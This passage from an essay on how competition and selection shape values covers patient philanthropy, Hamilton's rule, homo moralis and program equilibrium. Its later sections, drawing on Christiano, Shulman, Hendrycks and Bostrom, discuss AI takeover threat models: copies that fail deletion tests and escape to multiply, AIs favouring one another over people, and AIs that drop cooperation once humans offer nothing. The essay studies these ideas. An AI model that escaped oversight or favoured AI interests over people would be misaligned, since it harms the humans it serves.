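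The rates are invented, and one group of fanatics is unlikely to spread faster than everyone else forever. Altruists may also gain from being better informed and more willing to compromise. But caution could hold them back, because someone who worries about unforeseen harm, and about whether her own values are right, will hesitate before doing anything drastic, unlike a zealot, or a politician who only wants to win the next election. Such a politician's decisions can still shape the next century.

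### The costs of waiting

Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year that the donor, her heirs or her trustees lose interest in the hospital. The chance that her fortune is still meant for patients is 49 percent after 70 years and 0.7 percent after 500. These are the same figures as for a donor who gives away 1 percent a year and competes with a rival who spends nothing, except that here the patients get nothing.

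Goals can also drift from selfish to generous, as when a miser's granddaughter builds a hospital. If this happened as often as the reverse, drift would not harm altruists as a group. Christiano's example of the charity that hires from the general population suggests that goals usually drift towards those of most people, which would be as bad for unusually determined misers as for unusually generous donors.

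Trammell argued in the interview *How becoming a 'patient philanthropist' could allow you to do far more* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020) that the benefits of waiting to give outweigh financial risks and changes in values. The money grows, and later donors will know more about how to use it. At 5 percent a year, 1,000 becomes about 30,000 in 70 years. If a treatment still costs 1,000 then, a donor who waits can treat about 30 people instead of one.

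But a patient who is dying this year can't wait 70 years. And if the price of saving a life rises by 5 percent a year, because other people have already paid for the cheapest treatments, the 30,000 will still save only one life. For some causes, nobody can estimate the trend. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* notes that there is no simple model of how the cost of reducing existential risk, meaning threats such as human extinction, changes over time. Money saved to reduce that risk would also be useless if extinction came before it was spent.

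A very patient donor may also never find a good time to stop waiting. Trammell's paper includes the standard formula for the fraction of a fortune that a person should spend each year:

α = (rγ − r + δ) / γ

Here r is the interest rate, δ is impatience and γ again measures how fast extra spending loses value. At an interest rate of 5 percent, someone with γ = 1 and an impatience of 1 percent should spend 1 percent a year. But if a donor supports a cause so large that her γ is only 0.5, α is minus 3 percent. A negative fraction means that no best plan exists, because whatever date she picks for spending the money, one year later would be better. If she keeps waiting, she can survive in the market indefinitely, but her patients will receive nothing.

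Governments may not let her wait that long. Private foundations in the United States generally have to pay out about 5 percent of their assets a year. A bill introduced in the Senate in 2021 would have imposed payout rules on donor-advised funds, which hold money people have set aside for charity. Within 70 years, as the table shows, a donor who pays out 5 percent a year falls to about a quarter of the wealth of a rival who consumes 3 percent. Trammell found that when impatient funders control most of the money for a cause, a very patient funder with a small share would give up nearly her whole budget to escape a minimum payout.

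### Rivals a donor can't copy

In comments on the strategy-stealing post, Wei Dai doubted that people could copy a cleverer rival's plans, because people make mistakes, including failing to understand complicated strategies. He argued that an AI that defers to its owner's short-term wishes would inherit those mistakes, while an AI pursuing its own goals would not. Christiano replied that he meant broader wishes than "start a car company", and that an owner could tell the AI to gain influence and keep the owner in control of it. He agreed that people might hand their resources to AIs with the wrong goals because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

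An altruist may also understand a plan but refuse to follow it. In his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave several examples. A rival may lie and steal when she won't. The most effective plan may cause the suffering she wants to prevent. She may have frail humans to protect. She may also spend resources on making sure that her successors share her values, while a rival who doesn't care what its successors want can save those resources.

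Carlsmith worried most about agents that want only to grow and consume as fast as possible, which he compared to locusts. Suppose that burning up a galaxy would let a probe reach the next one 1 percent faster. An altruist who wants people to live in the galaxy would hate to waste it, and so would a rival that wants to turn it into paperclips. A locust would lose nothing it values by burning it. The altruist and the paperclip-maker might agree to slow down, but the locust has no reason to join them.

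How much this matters depends on facts about space that nobody knows. If a settled galaxy is easy to defend, the altruist can let the locusts pass and keep what she has. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance of that at perhaps 80 percent, and so expected unrestrained locusts to reduce the future's value by about 20 percent. Carlsmith was less confident. He also pointed out that locusts would have to be highly intelligent to build spaceships and might be conscious, so the universe might still contain something of value even if they won.

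### A 5 percent handicap

Christiano suggested in the comments on Arbital's article that a kind goal might also make a mind slightly worse at everything it does. He imagined a powerful mind made up of many internal processes, some of which get better at multiplying than at doing their job. A mind with a demanding goal has to keep suppressing these processes, much as a company has to stop its departments from growing for their own sake. A mind that only wants to expand could perhaps let them compete.

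Complicated goals also take up memory. If a mind devotes only a billionth of its memory to its goals, its smaller parts can't consult them and may work towards something slightly different. The mind could store a short pointer instead, such as "do whatever it says in that envelope", but even the pointer might be longer than the simplest possible goal. Christiano thought human values were much more likely to have this problem than a wish for paperclips.

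Yudkowsky asked whether it would matter if such a mind were 95 percent as efficient as its rivals. Christiano answered with a toy model in which two projects race and the more productive one takes over the world. Luck affects productivity so much in this model that a project one standard deviation above the typical level is twice as productive. A project with a 5 percent handicap wins about 48 percent of the time. Christiano called a loss of that size "regrettable but far from catastrophic", and guessed that the real loss might be a few tenths of a percent, given everything else he believed.

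The result assumes a single race between two projects. With ten projects, the same handicap cuts a project's chance of winning from 10 percent to about 9, a proportionally larger loss. Christiano also noted that a handicap matters more over time if luck averages out. If the project with the better average over 100 independent rounds wins, the handicapped one wins about 30 percent of the time. Over 1,000 rounds, it wins about 5 percent of the time. So an altruistic AI could easily survive a short competition for power but still lose a very long one, unless somebody ended it.

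Christiano was more worried about people underestimating the handicap. He thought it was easy to argue carelessly that a safe way of building AI is 10 percent as effective as the alternative when it is really 0.0001 percent as effective. In his two-project race, a project 10 percent as productive as its rival would win about one time in a hundred, while one 0.0001 percent as productive would have practically no chance.

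## When evolution favours selfish or cooperative preferences

In the market theorems, an investor's return depends on prices and luck, not on whether anyone likes or trusts her. Most agents also need partners or neighbours, whose behaviour can depend on what sort of agent they are dealing with. Since the 1960s, biologists have studied how this affects selection.

Suppose some birds call out when they see a hawk, which warns other birds but makes the caller slightly easier to catch. If a caller's neighbours are a random sample of the species, silent birds benefit from other birds' calls as much as callers do, but only callers take the risk. Callers therefore leave fewer chicks than silent birds, and a gene for calling declines, however many lives the calls save.

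The biologist Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, remarked that almost all the mathematical models of selection left no room for a trait that on average harms its bearer. If selection followed these models strictly, species would show no social behaviour beyond mating and parental care.

### Selfish genes and unselfish animals

Hamilton's solution was to count copies of the gene wherever they are. A bird that carries a rare gene for calling has a sibling nearby, and the chance that the sibling inherited the same gene is one half. If the call costs the caller c offspring and gives the sibling b extra offspring, the gene gains on balance when

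r · b > c

where r is the degree of relationship, which is 1/2 for full siblings, 1/4 for half-siblings, 1/8 for cousins and 1 for clones. A call that costs 1 and brings the hearer 3 is worth making for a sibling, since half of 3 is more than 1, but not for a half-sibling. In Hamilton's model world, no animal gives its life for a single brother, but every animal would do so to save more than two.

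The rule also sets a limit on taking. An animal should rob its sibling if it can use more than half of what the sibling loses. It should take a great deal from a distant cousin even if it wastes most of it. Evolution never favours handing something over when the receiver gains exactly what the giver loses, although between clones such a transfer makes no difference.

Bees, wasps and ants are Hamilton's most famous case. A male passes the same genes to all his daughters, so sisters with one father are related by 3/4, more closely than a mother is to her daughter. In *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II*, also from 1964, Hamilton reasoned that a young female would therefore do better, other things being equal, to help her mother raise another sister than to raise a daughter herself. But a honeybee queen mates with about eight males, which lowers the average relatedness between her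 daughters to about 5/16, and he found it rather surprising that workers remain so devoted to sisters like these. He suggested that colony life, once established, was efficient enough to compensate for the lower relatedness.

Biologists sometimes call genes selfish because the ones that spread are the ones that leave the most copies. But genes have no motives, and the animals they help to build may be quite unselfish. A worker bee spends her life raising her sisters, much as the parents in Hansson and Stuart's model save for their descendants.

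Family matters in Hamilton's rule only because relatives are likely to carry the same gene. Anything else that makes agents interact with their own type more often than they would by chance has a similar effect. Economists call this tendency assortment. Hamilton expected the most generous behaviour in species whose members stay close to where they were born, because their neighbours are mostly kin.

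### What an agent wants and what it earns

Hamilton's animals act on inherited instincts. A cleverer agent looks at its situation and decides what to do, so selection can shape its behaviour only by shaping what it wants. Economists study this using the indirect evolutionary approach, which Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari pioneered in 1992. In these models, agents choose whatever they prefer, but the number of offspring or copies they leave depends on their material payoff, such as food or money. An odd preference can spread if it earns its holder a higher payoff.

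If goals are hidden and chance alone decides who meets whom, nobody can earn more by wanting something other than earnings. A partner who can't see your goals can't respond to them, so your goals affect your income only through your own choices, and an agent that cares only about income makes the most profitable ones. Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001), in *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences*, found that selfish preferences are stable under these conditions in a wide range of environments. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, found that when nobody can see anyone else's preferences, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no one could earn more by changing only their own action.

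If others can see your goals, those goals may change how they treat you. Suppose Dora and Carla go into business together. Each can work up to five hours a day, and each hour one works makes the other's hours more productive. A partner who works x hours while the other works y earns x(y + 3 − x), after an allowance for her own tiredness. Two selfish partners would each work 3 hours and earn 9. But Dora values a dollar for Carla a third as much as a dollar for herself, and Carla knows it. Carla expects Dora to work longer, which makes Carla's own time more valuable, so Carla works longer too. Dora ends up working 3.75 hours and Carla about 3.4.

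| | A selfish person earns | An altruist like Dora earns |
|---|---|---|
| Goals visible, partner selfish | 9 | 9.8 |
| Goals visible, partner altruistic | 11.4 | 13.5 |
| Goals hidden, nearly everyone selfish | 9 | 8.75 |
| Goals hidden, nearly everyone altruistic | 14.1 | 13.5 |

When goals are visible, an altruist earns more than a selfish person would with the same kind of partner. Dora earns less than Carla, who makes 11.4 from their partnership. But in a mostly selfish population, hardly anyone has a partner like Dora. The typical selfish person earns 9, which is less than Dora earns, so people like her multiply. When goals are hidden, Carla assumes Dora is selfish too and works 3 hours. Dora's extra half-hour of work then reduces her net earnings, and her type dies out.

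The altruists in this example still spread if partners can see each other's goals in only a quarter of their dealings and know which dealings those are. In 1998 Helmut Bester and Werner Güth concluded more generally that selection can favour altruism when people can observe each other's preferences and one person's effort makes another's more worthwhile.

### Visible goals can also reward aggression

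The second condition matters. Two bakeries share a town, and the price of a loaf is 12 minus the total number of loaves they bake, in thousands. Ingredients cost nothing. If both owners want only profit, each bakes 4, the price is 4, and each earns 16. Now suppose everyone knows that one owner loves being the biggest baker in town and will bake 6 whatever happens. Her rival's best reply is to cut back to 3. The price falls to 3, she earns 18 and he earns 9. By caring about something besides profit, she makes more profit than a profit-seeker would. If she were instead a kind baker, known to bake only 3 to leave room for her rival, he would bake 4.5 and she would earn 13.5.

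Economists have found the same effect in models of managers whose contracts reward sales as well as profits. So visible goals can favour bullies as well as altruists, depending on whether other people back down when someone is firm. But bullies do badly against each other, since two owners who both insist on baking 6 drive the price to zero.

In an earlier version of *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences*, Ok and Vega-Redondo found that when people interact in small groups and their goals are visible, preferences that take account of what others get can destabilise a selfish population. Dekel and colleagues found that if goals are fully visible, a stable outcome must be efficient. In the bakery example, suppose an owner wants to bake only 3 when she meets another owner like herself, but otherwise seeks profit. She earns 16 against ordinary bakers, the same as they earn against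 each other. When two owners of her type meet, they bake 3 each, the price is 6, and each earns 18, so her type spreads.

The outcome is efficient for the bakers, but their customers now pay 6 for a loaf instead of 4. When selection favours cooperation, the cooperation is among the agents who do the selecting and multiplying, and it may leave others worse off.

People can also use what they see to choose their partners. In 1987 the economist Robert Frank argued that a conscience can benefit its owner if others can recognise it, even if recognising it takes some effort. In the trading example from the dispute over egoism, two traders gain 3 each from an honest exchange and 1 each if both cheat, while a lone cheat gains 5 and the victim nothing. Suppose honest traders each spend 0.5 on checking strangers and deal only with honest ones. They earn 2.5 each, while the cheats can trade only with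 one another and earn 1. But once more than five-sixths of traders are honest, trading without checking earns an honest trader more than 2.5 on average, so honest traders stop checking and cheats begin to prosper. The population settles at about 83 percent honest, with a permanent minority of cheats.

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, looked for conditions that hold across many such cases. They thought that making predictions required following the whole mix of preferences over time, so they did this instead of asking only whether a settled population can resist newcomers.

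### Homo moralis

When people can't see each other's goals, evolution favours selfishness only if they are paired at random, which they rarely are. A new attitude usually begins in one family, school or town, and people mostly deal with those nearby. In *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2013) studied which preferences evolution favours when goals are hidden but people with the same preferences meet more often than they would by chance. They let almost any preferences compete, including selfish, altruistic and envious ones, and the kind that came out ahead was one they had not specified in advance.

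An agent of this kind, which they named homo moralis, chooses an action x to maximise

(1 − k) · π(x, y) + k · π(x, x)

Here π(x, y) is the agent's payoff from doing x when the partner does y. The first part is the payoff the agent expects, and the second is the payoff it would get if the partner also did x. The number k, between 0 and 1, is the agent's degree of morality. An agent with k = 0 is purely selfish, while an agent with k = 1 does whatever would be best if everyone did it, which resembles Immanuel Kant's rule that you should act only on principles you could want everyone to follow.

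The main result is that selection favours the k that equals the degree of assortment, which Alger and Weibull write as σ. When a type is very rare, σ is the chance that one of its members meets another. Suppose everyone in a population does x, and a few newcomers do y. A newcomer meets a resident with probability 1 − σ and another newcomer with probability σ, so its average payoff is

(1 − σ) · π(y, x) + σ · π(y, y)

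Residents with k = σ already maximise this. They have chosen the action that would be best for a newcomer, so any newcomer that acts differently earns less. Alger and Weibull also show that, under some technical conditions, a population that behaves differently from these residents can be invaded.

If each child copies the values of one parent chosen at random, σ for dealings between siblings is 1/2, the same as Hamilton's r. Alger and Weibull also imagine business students in classes of 100. A teacher with new ideas about ethics influences 40 members of one class, and half of all graduates go into partnership with a classmate. The chance that one of the 40 goes into partnership with another of the 40 is 1/2 times 39/99, or about 0.2.

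The size of the payoffs does not affect the k that selection favours. Fining people for bad behaviour would change what they do but, in this model, would not weaken their morality over the generations. Selfishness can survive selection if σ is zero, or if an agent's payoff doesn't depend on what others do, as when a farmer chooses which vegetables to grow to eat herself.

### How moral is moral enough?

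In the traders' dilemma, cooperating means trading honestly and defecting means cheating. An agent with a degree of morality k values its options like this:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 3k |
| Defect | 5 − 4k | 1 |

If the partner cooperates, defecting brings 5, but it would bring 1 if both players defected, so its value is 5(1 − k) + 1k, or 5 − 4k. Cooperating is worth 3 because it brings 3 now and would also bring 3 if both players did it. Cooperating with a cooperator is therefore best when k is at least 0.5, and 0.5 is the degree of morality that selection favours between siblings.

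Below that value, the agent's best action can depend on what its partner does. At k = 0.4, cheating an honest partner is worth 3.4 and trading honestly is worth 3, so the agent cheats. If the partner cheats, honesty is worth 1.2 and cheating is worth 1, so the agent is honest. No population can settle on either action, because each is the best reply only to the other.

The 0.5 threshold also assumes that an agent must choose a single action. Alger and Weibull let agents randomise, and then an agent with k = 0.5 facing someone certain to cooperate does best by cooperating half the time, which it values at 3.125. With randomising, everyone cooperates only if k is at least 2/3, and nobody does if k is 1/4 or less. Between those values, agents cooperate a fraction (4k − 1)/(1 + k) of the time, which is two-thirds at k = 0.5. The business partners, with a k of 0.2, would always cheat. Their morality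 would not change their behaviour in this game, so selection would not remove purely selfish partners either. A little assortment may not be enough to produce any cooperation when cheating is this profitable.

Homo moralis is not selfish, but it is not altruistic either, since its formula gives no weight to the partner's payoff. Alger and Weibull illustrate the difference with an example from Ariel Rubinstein. In a certain country, two people who meet earn something only if they act differently, in which case the one who takes the first action gets 2 and the other gets 1. Everyone there always takes the first action, so they all earn nothing. A selfish visitor takes the second action, earns 1 and brings each host 2. A full altruist would do the same. But a visitor with k = 1 does what would be best if everyone did it, which is to toss a coin. This brings each host only 1 on average, so the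 hosts would prefer the selfish visitor.

*Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists* disputes the theorem itself. It gives a counterexample and a way to repair the proof, but also shows that the result fails if agents can settle into mixed equilibria or coordinate on different roles. With mixed equilibria, any stable preference leads to the same behaviour as ordinary altruism, in which an agent adds some fraction of the other's payoff to its own. The dispute is over which unselfish preference assortment favours, so neither side supports assuming pure selfishness.

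### Copies that meet copies

Copyable minds could have far more assortment than any human family. If copies of Carla mostly deal with other copies of Carla, a copy with a gene-like trait will almost certainly have a partner with the same trait. Relatedness (r) between clones is 1, so Hamilton's rule favours any sacrifice that gives another copy more than the giver loses. Hamilton predicted that clones would compete only where competition benefits the whole clone. He thought the cells of an animal's body fit this prediction fairly well.

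But Hamilton also noticed that free-living microbes that reproduce by copying themselves compete about as hard as sexual species do. One reason he gave was that the first carrier of a new mutation has no relatives who share it. If a single copy among 1,000 honest Carlas becomes a cheat, all her partners are still honest, and she earns 5 from each exchange while they earn 3 from each other. If the clan makes more copies of its best earners, it will copy her. Hamilton expected cheats to spread more slowly in the later stages, because they harm each other, but not to stop spreading. So a clan of identical copies will stay honest only if something keeps the copies identical or makes cheats deal mainly with other cheats.

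An animal's body partly solves this by starting each generation from a single cell. In *Volvox*, a green alga that forms balls of about 10,000 cells, only 14 rounds of division separate the first cell from the last, which leaves few chances for mutations. Software could do much better by comparing itself with spare copies, as the space probes would.

Shulman (2010) argued in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that selection would push uploads towards superorganisms, groups of related copies willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Human workers get tired, bored and distracted, but a superorganism could save one member at its most alert, start a fresh copy for each short task, and delete that copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply output several times over for jobs that take less than an hour. The group could also test different training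 methods on thousands of copies, keep the best copies and delete the rest.

In the market for contract lawyers, a computer costs 20 a year. A lineage whose members want nothing for themselves and get twice as much work from each computer could do Carla's job for 10. Carla needs 25, so she would lose the work to them, just as she would to a program that wanted no pay.

Shulman saw that copies could be willing to accept deletion because of very different goals. One copy may sacrifice itself for a cause, as a soldier does. Another may regard its fellow copies as itself, so that being deleted is no worse for it than forgetting an evening, as Hanson had suggested in 1994. In a survey of philosophers that Shulman cites, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought the person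 dies. A copy that holds the first view and cares only about "itself" might behave exactly like an altruist towards its clan, and selection would then preserve both kinds of copy without favouring either.

Even an upload that cared only about its own future might create loyal copies. If A is about to split into B and C and cares equally about both, it will want them to care equally about each other. Otherwise, they might waste resources fighting over things A would have been happy for either to have.

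The argument is a sketch, and it depends heavily on copies staying loyal until they are deleted. A copy that agreed to deletion may later change its mind. Shulman proposes testing copies exhaustively, inspecting their software and deleting them before their values drift. If the tests miss a few that would rather escape, those are the selfish mutants, and they have every reason to copy themselves. In a seminar that January, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman extended the argument from uploads to intelligent programs of any kind, which might accept deletion more readily if they lacked a human fear of death.

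### Programs that read each other

Two unrelated minds may also be able to cooperate if each can read the other's code. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) considered players who each submit a program that can read the other player's program before choosing a move. In the traders' dilemma, both players can submit a program that cooperates if the two programs' texts are identical and defects if they aren't.

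If both players submit this program, both earn 3. A player who switches to any other program, even one that differs by a single word, faces a partner that defects, and so earns at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching, so the pair of programs is an equilibrium, even though the players meet only once and are entirely selfish. Neither has to trust the other's character, because the programs commit them to cooperating.

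Tennenholtz proved a more general result. In games with any number of players, a program equilibrium can produce any way of playing that gives each player at least as much as they could secure if all the others tried to hold them down. In the traders' dilemma each player can secure 1, so one equilibrium has the first player always cooperate and the second cooperate half the time. The first earns 1.5 on average and the second 4. The first player would like a better deal, but any change to their program triggers the punishment. Readable code can therefore enforce a lopsided bargain as well as a fair one, and two players who both submit "always defect" are also in equilibrium.

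The identical-text program is fragile too, because two such programs will defect on each other if their code is formatted differently. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, designed programs that can cooperate without being identical and that others cannot exploit. One such program looks for a proof that the other will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that when two of these programs meet, both searches succeed, even though each program's cooperation depends on the other's.

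For these programs to work, the code they read must also be the code that runs. In Tennenholtz's setting, a shared computer runs every program, so nobody can show one program and use another. Without a shared computer, a company could publish a friendly program, secretly run one that cheats, and get the payoff of 5 for being the only cheat.

Dora's visible goals gave her an advantage in her partnership because her partner could count on her to work hard. But if Carla can submit a binding program that works equally hard for any partner who does the same, Dora's kindness no longer gives her an extra advantage. Selection may then favour trustworthy agents whether or not their trustworthiness comes from altruism. That would still count against the theory that cheats will win.

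### Loyal to whom?

Each of these routes to cooperation applies only to certain partners. Hamilton saw that if animals could recognise others carrying the same genes, they would tend to help them and to fight and rob the rest. Herring gulls do something close to this with their young. In Niko Tinbergen's experiments, parents accepted strange chicks for the first few days after hatching but drove them away by the end of the first week, around when chicks begin to wander into other nests. Terns that nest in trees, where chicks can't wander, never learn to recognise their own.

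Alger and Weibull get the same pattern from their equation. If people can see which group a stranger belongs to, selection works separately on dealings within groups and dealings between them. A new attitude starts in one group, so someone who holds it never meets another holder from a different group, and σ between groups is zero. In the business students example, selection would favour a k of 39/99, or about 0.39, towards classmates and a k of zero towards everyone else. In the traders' dilemma, the same person would cooperate with a classmate about 41 percent of the time and always cheat an outsider. Alger and Weibull mention language, ethnicity, nationality and religion as possible markers of group membership.

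Members' willingness to sacrifice themselves can make a group more dangerous to outsiders. Shulman imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Either could destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90 percent of the attacker's population. For a country of self-concerned individuals, this would be a catastrophe, since each would face a 90 percent chance of death. A superorganism could use the spoils of war to replace the copies it lost, and would treat their deletion as routine. Its members' willingness to die helps them work well together, but it also removes one of the main reasons not to attack.

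Nearly all of these arrangements would exclude biological humans. They aren't copies of any AI and can't publish their source code, and a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself will defect against any human, however kind. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks has also warned that AI systems might favour one another over people. People would be safer where they can make an AI's work more productive, as in Dora's partnership, or where they can tell which AIs are honest and choose which to deal with. But an AI that cooperates with people only for those reasons has no reason to continue once they have nothing left to offer.

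*Creating a Cooperative Future* (Omohundro, 2009) describes the history of life more hopefully, as a series of rising levels of cooperation. Small organisms joined to form complex cells, cells formed bodies, and bodies formed hives, tribes and countries. Each new level created structures that encouraged cooperation below it. This describes what happens inside each unit well, but cooperation within a unit need not extend to others. A lion's cells, for example, cooperate almost perfectly while the lion preys on zebras.

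Shulman advised choosing, testing and training the first emulations for benevolence, so that the superorganisms that grew from them would start with goals closer to human ones. A lineage that gave some of its output to people would be in the same position as the generous shopkeeper. Its copies could trust one another completely, but would still have to compete with lineages whose copies were just as loyal to one another and gave nothing away.

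## Whether coordination can limit competition

In his 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom asked whether anyone could change the rules of a competition that generous lineages seem bound to lose. He argued against the comforting view that evolution, having produced brains, language and science, will keep moving in directions people would welcome.

### Two bad futures

In Bostrom's first scenario, uploads hire specialised software modules for one task after another. An upload hands over its arithmetic, then its writing, and finally pays a module to read its goals and manage its affairs. Uploads that prefer to do these things themselves are like people who grow their own vegetables, and they fall behind. In the end the economy could be immensely rich but may consist entirely of modules and assemblies of modules, none of them conscious, which would leave nobody to enjoy the wealth.

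In the second scenario, the workers stay conscious but do only dull work. Humour, love, games, art and parenting disappear because they no longer help anyone multiply.

Bostrom did not predict either future. Skills might work best in bundles about the size of a human mind, for example, in which case few uploads would outsource their thinking. But he saw little reason to rely on that, or on the fact that people enjoy art and leisure now. People today are badly adapted to their surroundings. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to every sperm bank that accepted him, and hardly any men do. People also reproduce slowly, so the economy can outgrow the population and leave them with a surplus, whereas uploads could double their numbers in days.

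Art might survive as a form of display, as the peacock's tail does. Bostrom had doubts about this too. Uploads that copy themselves have no mates to impress. Lenders already judge a borrower's wealth by bank statements rather than watches, and an auditor could inspect an upload's mind directly instead of relying on display. Some displays would also be no loss if they disappeared, such as the Kwakiutl ceremonies in which rival chiefs destroyed their own wealth.

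Bostrom calls agents that keep consciousness and such interests eudaemonic, and sometimes hobbyists. Suppose hobbyists' wealth grows 4 percent a year, while the wealth of toilers, who only work, grows 5 percent. Hobbyists need not be altruists, but they share the generous shopkeeper's problem, since they may keep getting richer while their share of all wealth shrinks. Bostrom would still call the result a disaster, because the toilers would have taken space, sunlight and matter that could have supported better lives. He also doubted that such a weak minority could keep its property.

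### Taxing the toilers

One remedy would be to stop toilers from appearing. Careful copying can prevent random mutations, but a mind can also change as it learns or adds new modules. Some people alive today would also happily copy themselves and give up leisure permanently. Bostrom saw no practical and ethical way to remove such people from the population.

The other remedy is to change which choices are profitable. A ban on outsourcing would be wasteful, since modules often do the job better, so Bostrom preferred to tax it and subsidise the kinds of mind people value. Suppose hobbyists own 100 units of wealth and earn 4 a year, while toilers own 900 and earn 45. A 2 percent tax on the toilers' income raises 0.9. If that money goes to the hobbyists every year, both groups' wealth grows at 4.9 percent a year, and the hobbyists keep their tenth of the world's wealth indefinitely.

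People who value hobbyists could in principle pay for this themselves. Bostrom gave three reasons why they might not pay enough. Toilers may steal from the hobbyists or buy laws that favour toilers. The hobbyists' values may change over generations. And if a million people want art to exist in the distant future, each may leave the others to pay for it.

The authority running the policy must be able to tell hobbyists from toilers, or toilers will take up hobbies to collect the subsidy. It must also stop toilers from rewriting the tax law. Finally, it must have no rivals, because otherwise selection would act among countries instead of people. A neighbouring country made up only of toilers would grow at 5 percent a year, against the first country's 4.9. If the two started at the same size, the first would be 62 percent of its neighbour's size after 500 years and less than 1 percent after 5,000.

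This is why Bostrom thought that only a singleton could reliably control evolution. By these numbers, a cheap subsidy would also take a very long time to ruin a country, at least at today's growth rates. But Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, thought that the economy might start to double every two weeks within this century. At that pace, 5,000 years of growth at 5 percent a year would take less than 14 years. A country that saw the danger coming might also drop its subsidy long before it had to.

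A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance, or even a moral code that everyone enforces. It could leave most of life alone. To govern distant colonies, it could build every coloniser with a basic desire to obey its laws and to pass that desire on, and it could delay settling space until it knew how to do this. But Michael Wilson, who discussed the essay on another mailing list in October 2004, pointed out that stopping minds from harming one another would not stop them from competing, unless the singleton also kept the conscious ones apart from the rest.

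Bostrom allowed that hobbyists might survive without any such plan. If a war broke out, some of them could join the winning side, and they would be safe afterwards if its members had bound themselves permanently to the alliance. But that alliance would be a singleton, and war is a destructive way to create one. He also warned that a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent, and he treated whether to promote a singleton now as a separate question.

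### The race for empty stars

In a paper that Bostrom cites, Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, had worked out what might happen if nobody controlled the settlement of space. He assumed that colonists differ in their values, that each colony can act on its own, and that an unclaimed star belongs to whoever lands first. A small "seed" lands at a star, builds up an economy there and sends out more seeds. If a colony stays s years before launching seeds that fly a distance x at speed v, its line advances at an average speed of

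x / (s + x/v)

Colonists who stay 1,000 years at each stop and then fly 10 light-years at half the speed of light advance at about 1 percent of light speed. Colonists who stay only 100 years advance at about 8 percent. After 10,000 years, the faster group is about 830 light-years out, while the slower group is fewer than 100 light-years out and has the faster group's colonies ahead of it.

Colonies can only hurry so much, because many seeds die on the way. The number of seeds that a colony can expect to deliver is R / (C · A), where R is the resources the colony has built up, C is the resources needed to make one seed, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the flight. Hanson showed that the expected number delivered falls to one at the very front. If a colony could deliver two, members who had left a little earlier or flown a little farther could still have delivered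 one, and they would now be in front.

So the leading colonists spend everything they have on speed. Hanson compared them to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the thick trunks mostly untouched. Those who fall behind but keep their ancestors' values hurry after the front instead of staying to build lasting civilisations. In the 2008 chapter he described this life as tough and without luxuries, though he thought the colonists could still find happiness in it. He gave the scenario at least a 5 percent chance of applying to at least 5 percent of humanity's descendants.

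The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman expected selection to favour peaceful civilisations over aggressive ones, which would destroy themselves with their own weapons before they could settle the galaxy. But by their own account the peacefulness would have to extend, very precisely, to every state and every individual, so such a civilisation would already have solved the problem of coordination.

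Wei Dai objected in March 1998 that regions might need to race only at their borders and could leave their interiors alone. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for long but said someone would have to build a model to find out. *Space races* points out that Hanson's colonists make many short hops, so selection acts over many generations, whereas a model of long-range settlement has only a few. Hanson noted that his model left out property rights and coordination among colonies.

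In his later chapter, Hanson argues that control would have to begin while the region around Earth is still growing and inventing quickly, when it can send richer and better-equipped forces after anyone who breaks the rules. Once technology stops improving, nobody can catch a colonist who left early at close to the speed of light. To hold the frontier back after that, a central government would have had to make sure for a million years that all colonists had nearly the same personality, and that each of them worked to keep their neighbours and descendants the same. Bostrom's plan to build obedience into every colonist is of this kind, and Hanson evidently finds it less plausible than Bostrom does.

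### Why Hanson distrusts a world government

Hanson also doubts that such control would be wise. In *Will World Government Rot?* he grants that larger-scale government can prevent wars and deal with problems such as global warming. But a single government is a single point of failure, and without outside rivals it can suppress dissent and concentrate on internal quarrels.

Hanson adds that a world government may decay. Large programs become harder to change as their parts grow entangled, until someone replaces them from scratch. Older firms grow more slowly than young ones, and empires fall. But whole industries and ecosystems keep improving, because new members replace those that fail. Hanson asks which of these a world government would resemble, and does not claim to know. The comparison is hard to test because every state in history has had neighbours, and some states fell because of them.

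A post at Econlib (2005) argues that a dictatorship that wants to last has to find reliable successors, but also has to expose them to demoralising outside influences or fall behind its freer rivals. The post's worry is that a world dictatorship would have no rivals and so would not face this problem. An essay from the Cato Institute makes the related point that ordinary citizens could no longer escape a bad government by moving.

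A weak or clumsy world government might soon collapse, so Hanson worries more about a capable one. He invented futarchy, a system in which people choose the goals and use betting markets to pick the policies most likely to achieve them. In *Beware Competent World Govt* he admits he had overlooked the worst case, a world government that works well and has bad goals. If it were told to preserve itself and keep its residents content, it might block rivals very effectively while the population dwindled to nothing.

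Hanson has been developing the theory behind this fear since April 2024, when he published *Beware Cultural Drift*, the first essay listed in *My Culture Posts*. He thinks cultures, like species, stay healthy because there are many of them and the ones that work badly die out. *3 Levels of Culture Fixes* lists four factors: the variety of cultures, the strength of selection, how fast their surroundings change, and how fast cultures change from within. Hanson thinks modern conditions are worse on all four. Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures have merged into a few hundred national ones, and then largely into one culture shared by the world's elites. Wealth and peace keep bad customs alive, the economy doubles in less than 20 years, and people admire activists who change customs without knowing whether the new ones will last.

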